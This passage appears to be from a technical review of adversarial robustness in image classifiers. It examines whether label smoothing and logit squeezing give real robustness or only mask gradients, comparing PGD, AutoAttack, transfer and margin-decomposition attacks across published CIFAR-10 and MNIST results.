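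| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps of ε/20 | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

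In the first four rows, the steps add up to the same distance, 2ε, and only their size changes. Smaller steps should help the attacker, and they helped slightly against adversarial training. Against the smoothed network, however, one large step worked better than 20 small ones, which is another sign of gradient masking on Athalye and colleagues' list. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks in Shafahi and colleagues' main results don't show this sign, because PGD did more damage than FGSM to every one of them.

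The next three attacks are refinements of PGD. MultiTargeted restarts 18 times, each time using a margin loss aimed at a different wrong class. APGD takes 100 steps, which start large and shrink automatically when progress stalls. Before each of its 20 restarts, Output Diversified Initialization searches for a starting point where the network's outputs differ from those at the previous one. This last attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with label smoothing to almost zero.

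Fu and colleagues concluded that the choice of starting point mattered most, then the step size, then the loss. This ranking is approximate because each attack changed more than one thing at once, but two further results support it. Swapping cross-entropy for the margin loss in ordinary 20-step PGD made almost no difference (74.10%). When they ran Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, the smoothed network scored 37.83% if the search began at the original image and 8.49% if it began at a black one. The adversarially trained network scored 43.14% and 42.12% from the same starting points.

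The transfer result may be the most damaging one in practice. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, without access to the smoothed one, reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while PGD on its own gradients had left it at 74.83%. A second adversarially trained network scored higher on the transferred images (88.63%) than on clean ones (84.92%), which looks wrong, so the two figures probably come from different sets of images. This mismatch could hardly account for the 77-point gap between smoothing and adversarial training.

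Fu and colleagues still thought label smoothing was worth trying when someone needs a low level of defence quickly and with little computation. Their own transfer results make even that use doubtful, because anyone can train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and use it to make adversarial examples.

### Do the transfer results carry over to training with noise?

The smoothed CIFAR-10 networks of Shafahi and colleagues did much better under transfer. Leaving aside one probably faulty entry, those with noise of 20 or 30 kept between 67% and 72% accuracy against seven-step PGD. The noise may not explain the whole difference from 8.15%, because Fu and colleagues made their adversarial examples on an ordinary network, while Shafahi and colleagues used an adversarially trained one. The smoothed networks were trained without adversarial examples and are probably more similar to the ordinary kind, which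 would make the adversarially trained network the weaker source of attacks.

Noise probably explains part of it. For MNIST, Shafahi and colleagues made their transfer examples on an ordinary network, as Fu and colleagues did. Against these examples, smoothing with α = 0.95 scored 19.81% without noise and 87.87% with noise of 0.5, so the 8.15% is not a good estimate for the full recipe. The noise seems to give some real protection against examples made on another network, but this is weaker than robustness to an attacker who searches the defended network itself.

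Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, studied the combination of noise and smoothing and concluded that it does not increase robustness. They observed that the loss of a robust network curves only gently around an image, and used this to build a measure of attack strength and robustness. They applied this measure, along with a test for masking based on black-box attacks, to networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image collections. The performance of some "false defense" models was as much as 32% lower than under earlier measures. That is the largest drop among several models, so it can't be subtracted from the figures in the 2019 paper. The conclusion still matters more here than that of Fu and colleagues, because it concerns smoothing with the noise included.

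*Guidance Through Surrogate* treats label smoothing as a potential cause of gradient masking even within adversarial training. Wu and colleagues gained only half a point from smoothing, and a gain that small could as easily come from a slightly less effective attack as from a slightly more robust network.

### AutoAttack as the standard test

Mosbach and colleagues had to find the right step size by hand, and an evaluator who hoped for a good result had little reason to look for it. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, removes most of these choices, including the step size. It combines four attacks: two versions of APGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label; and Square Attack. Square Attack is a useful addition because it did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in the AutoAttack evaluation, as Andriushchenko and colleagues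 report.

Fu and colleagues labelled the source column for the APGD row in the table above "AutoAttack", but they ran only the cross-entropy version of APGD. The full AutoAttack set includes that attack, so running it could only have lowered the 6.86%. By 2026 AutoAttack was the usual entry test for a new defence, but a defence can do well on it and still fail against an attack designed for that defence, as the model that Zhang and colleagues retrained did.

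### The original CIFAR-10 networks

Mosbach and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues did not attack any of Shafahi and colleagues' own networks. The closest match to those among the networks they attacked is the MNIST one. But Shafahi and colleagues based their claim to have beaten adversarial training on results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they used Wide ResNets with a far larger squeezing weight than any that Mosbach and colleagues tried.

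Shafahi and colleagues' lowest reported accuracy for the squeezed CIFAR-10 network they tested most thoroughly is 40.94%, under a 1,000-step attack for which they reported no restarts. On Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network, better step settings lowered accuracy by 32 points, and restarts then lowered it by another 34. Those numbers can't be applied directly to a different network and dataset, but they give good reason to expect that an attack combining these methods would push the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy well below 40.94%.

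## Why would smoothed labels and small logits mislead an attack?

Stronger attacks found adversarial examples that ordinary PGD had missed in networks trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing, but these results don't show why PGD missed them. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the explanation starts with how the two training methods change the logits.

### A limit on the logit gap

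Ordinary labels put no limit on the best logit gap, but smoothed labels do, and Fu and colleagues showed why. Write K for the number of classes and M_i for the logit gap between the true class and wrong class i. The loss on smoothed labels is then

L = (α/K) · Σ M_i + ln(1 + Σ e^(−M_i))

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The second term is the ordinary loss, which falls ever more slowly as the gaps widen. The first term rises at a constant rate, so at some point the two balance. The slope of the loss with respect to a single gap M_u is

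∂L/∂M_u = α/K − e^(−M_u) / (1 + Σ e^(−M_i))

Suppose there are ten classes and all nine gaps equal m. Setting the slope to zero gives

m = ln((10 − 9α)/α)

which is about 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. The CIFAR-10 networks that Fu and colleagues trained came close to these values:

| α | Best gap from the formula | Approximate range of measured logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | −5.00 to 15 |
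| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) found that the range of the logits shrank from about 20 to 1.2 when the true class had a label value of 0.25. With their labels, the training loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by ln 3, or about 1.1.

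Label smoothing therefore amounts to a penalty on logits. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that it adds to the ordinary loss α times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 0, this penalty is 2α. Logit squeezing penalises the size of all the logits, regardless of the true class. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) linked the two methods. When there are two classes, and the true class has a positive logit and the other a negative one, the smoothing penalty is proportional to the sum of the logits' absolute values. The paper also reported that smoothing improved robustness to FGSM, its iterated form and two other attacks. All four attacks follow gradients, so we can't tell from these results whether smoothing made the models more robust or only masked their gradients.

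### Small logits alone protect nothing

Dividing all of a trained network's logits by ten changes neither the linear estimate ε_L nor the class with the highest logit on any image, so every adversarial example still works. PGD on the margin loss would also follow the same path as before, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If smoothing or squeezing hinders this attack, it must change how the logits vary around an image, not just their scale.

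For attacks on the cross-entropy loss, scale does matter. The gradient of that loss is a sum over the wrong classes, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability:

∇ₓL = Σ p_i · (∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y)

In the cat picture, dog has a probability of 0.117 and frog 0.016, so the attack pushes about seven times as hard towards dog as towards frog. Dividing the logits by ten changes these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.27, so the attack pushes almost as hard towards frog as towards dog, although frog's logit is still twice as far from cat's as dog's is.

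AutoAttack includes a loss that avoids this problem by dividing the margin loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. Croce and Hein introduced this loss in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). For the cat picture, it equals −0.5 both before and after dividing the logits by ten.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an adversarially trained model whose gradient masking was hard to detect without rescaling the logits. But logit scale can't be the main cause of any masking in Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, because switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

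### Flat regions

The linear estimate assumes that the logit gap keeps falling at its current rate. Suppose an attack moves every pixel along a fixed path, that t is the distance moved on the 0 to 255 scale, and that the logit gap along the path is

gap(t) = 1 − 2(t/8)⁴

The gap reaches zero at t ≈ 6.7, inside the usual bound of 8. Near the start, though, the curve is almost level, and the linear estimate is far too high:

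| Position t | Logit gap | Slope | Estimated distance left | True distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | −0.002 | 512 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.367 | −0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

At t = 1 the image appears safe by a factor of about ninety. Shafahi and colleagues took a high ratio of logit gap to gradient gap as a sign of robustness, but the ratio can also be high when a network's logits are flat around each image and the logit gap drops further away.

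*Guidance Through Surrogate* offers a reason why label smoothing might have this effect. In training, the loss gradient for each logit is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, and smoothed labels generally make that difference smaller. According to the paper, the network then learns a loss surface that is smooth near the training images, while adversarial regions remain further away. The argument is only a sketch, because the formula concerns the gradients that update the network, not those an attacker computes for the image.

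Summers and Dinneen found that moving just 1% of the label to the wrong classes raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, whereas accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually with the amount of smoothing. Such a small change to the labels is unlikely to have removed a third of the adversarial examples. It more likely changed the gradients at the original images, which are the only gradients FGSM uses.

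A flat region alone doesn't stop PGD, however, unless the gradient is exactly zero. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a slope of 0.002 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 100. Starting at t = 1 with steps of 2, it would reach 3, 5 and then 7, where the label has changed.

PGD fails if the sign of the gradient points the wrong way, or if the attack reaches a local maximum of the loss, where every small step lowers the loss. Suppose the logit gap in the example dipped slightly at t = 2 and rose again until t = 2.5. An attack with steps of 0.5 would hover around 2, while one with steps of 2 would jump from 1 to 3 and continue. A flat region makes such failures more likely, because a tiny bump can reverse the gradient's sign where the main slope is close to zero.

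### Bumps in the loss surface

Mosbach and colleagues looked for such bumps by plotting the cross-entropy loss around individual images along two random directions. They found that the loss surfaces of networks trained with squeezing or logit pairing can contain many local maxima. Shafahi and colleagues made similar plots for their squeezed CIFAR-10 network and saw smooth surfaces. The two results are compatible, since the networks, squeezing weights and bounds were different. A bumpy plot shows that local maxima exist in that plane, but a smooth plot can't rule them out elsewhere because it covers only two directions out of 3,072.

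Mosbach and colleagues also ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points on single MNIST images and plotted the loss each run reached. A loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3, guarantees a mistake, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and can't be the most likely of ten. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. The histograms in the main paper come from a network trained with clean logit pairing, the random pairing of ordinary images that led Kannan and colleagues to logit squeezing. The attacks that broke the squeezed network also cut this network's accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%, so the apparent robustness of the two networks probably has a similar cause.

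For label smoothing, the number of steps can matter as much as the starting point. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network with smoothing and no noise. Its accuracy was 34.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 7.2% under 1,000. The attack may be following a poor direction that slowly improves, since the extra steps would not have helped if it were stuck at a single local maximum.

Transferred examples succeeded against Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, which also suggests that its gradients pointed in poor directions, since useful directions existed that PGD didn't find by following them. Summers and Dinneen found much less transfer, with their smoothed network keeping 66.7% accuracy. But their transfer attack was weaker, as even an ordinary network kept 26.8% accuracy against examples from a separately trained copy.

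None of this explains why smoothing would change the shape of the surface in these ways. Fu and colleagues offered a one-dimensional sketch in which smoothing reduces the range of the logits and moves the points where the true and rival logits cross further apart, so that fewer of them lie within the bound. But shrinking all the logits by the same factor wouldn't move those points, so Fu and colleagues assumed the change of shape that they needed to explain. They acknowledged that they hadn't found the underlying reason, and Summers and Dinneen called the exact mechanism elusive.

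### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more specific way that the gradient can misdirect an attack. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises a rival class's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If the two parts point in different directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

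Their toy example has two classes and an input that starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers both logits, but the true class's logit falls faster at first, so the margin loss rises and the attack moves right. It ends at +2, where the true class still has the higher logit. Moving left would have raised the other class's logit above the true class's.

Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing causes this imbalance, because it trains the network to give all wrong classes the same logit. This tends to flatten those logits around the image, so that the true class's gradient dominates. To test this, they trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without smoothing of 0.5. They attacked the networks with PGD and with their own margin decomposition attack, which uses just one part of the loss for its first 20 steps and the whole loss for the remaining 80.

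| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD in both cases, but the stronger attack removed the whole gain. Smoothing also raised the measure of imbalance, especially with ordinary training. This table alone doesn't prove that imbalance was the cause, because the stronger attack also starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound, and large steps also help against bumps in the loss surface.

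Better evidence comes from four published defences, three of which combine adversarial training with label smoothing. Against these defences, 20 steps of PGD on the rival class's logit alone succeeded more often than 20 steps on the full margin loss. Dropping half of the objective should weaken an attack unless that half was misleading it. The four defences also passed the tests for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues proposed: PGD beat FGSM, black-box attacks did worse than PGD, and an unbounded attack always succeeded. On one of the defences, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, while margin decomposition lowered it to 45.07%.

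Fu and colleagues objected that imbalance was "quite absolute" as an explanation, and that an early version of the paper didn't say how smoothing would produce it. The version with the argument about equal wrong-class logits answers the second objection, but the first still has force. Fu and colleagues' own smoothed network showed classic signs of masking that the four defences lacked, since FGSM and transferred examples both fooled it more often than 20-step PGD did. Restarting the attack broke Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network but barely helped against the defence with imbalanced gradients. Imbalance probably explains some of the false robustness, but a single cause is unlikely to account for all these networks.

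### Adding the penalties to adversarial training

If adversarial training already makes a network robust, a penalty on its logits might still add something real. Kannan and colleagues' main method, adversarial logit pairing, was an early test. Mosbach and colleagues retrained it in several forms and attacked each with their best PGD settings and many restarts, at a bound of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

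| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 88.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% |
| Half adversarial, half ordinary images | 88.2% | 7.3% |
| The same with pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary images with pairing | 88.9% | 10.7% |

Pairing seems to help when at least half of the images are ordinary, and otherwise to do nothing or slight harm. Even the version in the last row has to generate adversarial examples for the pairing, so it still takes considerable computation. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about one point, so only the CIFAR-10 gains of three to four points are clearly larger than the error. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains reflected robustness or a distorted loss surface. They also tested a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and its accuracy fell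 from 31.8% to 3.6%.

Summers and Dinneen traced much of the benefit of pairing to smaller logits. The pairing penalty is the squared distance between two sets of logits, a for the original image and b for its adversarial version:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

The first and last terms are squeezing penalties, and only the middle one pairs the images. On CIFAR-10, adding plain squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing did. They then combined several such penalties, including mild label smoothing, and tested the result with a long PGD attack and with SPSA:

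| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 75.8% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.0% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined penalties | 68.5% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The combined method's lead over adversarial training shrank from 5.9 points under PGD to 2.5 under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen concluded that pairing and their own method both partly mask gradients but also add real robustness. The added robustness is less certain than the masking, because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images and SPSA can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did on Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network.

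Later results for label smoothing show the same shrinkage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added uniform smoothing to adversarial training on four image collections, among them SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They compared PGD with A³, a stronger attack that adapts its starting points. The table gives the change that smoothing made to accuracy under each attack, in percentage points:

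| Image collection | Change under PGD | Change under A³ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.76 | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.44 | +0.31 |
| SVHN | +13.32 | +3.24 |
| STL-10 | −0.83 | −1.07 |

On SVHN, three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared under the stronger attack. Wu and colleagues' half-point gain on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the small effects on the other datasets.

The strength of the attack used in training also matters. *Guidance Through Surrogate* describes CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step FGSM examples with large random starts. Without label smoothing, these networks had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Heavy smoothing raised that to about 75%, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. The effect was much smaller when training used ten attack steps. This agrees with the explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* of why one-step training fails.

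Uneven smoothing looks more promising. Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested smoothing the labels of difficult images more than those of easy ones, while keeping the average amount the same. This raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.20% to 42.01% on SVHN. They attribute the gain to the network memorising fewer difficult images, which has little to do with small logits as such. But the SVHN network scored 76.53% under PGD, 34 points more than under A³, so the same network can show both a real improvement and a large amount of masking.

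*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) varies the amount of smoothing by class. Smoothing difficult classes less and easy ones more raised accuracy on the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes and slightly improved the average, but these accuracies were measured only against PGD. Soft labels can also come from a second network's predictions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) says this method improves peak robustness and reduces overfitting, but that there is still no unified explanation of why it works.
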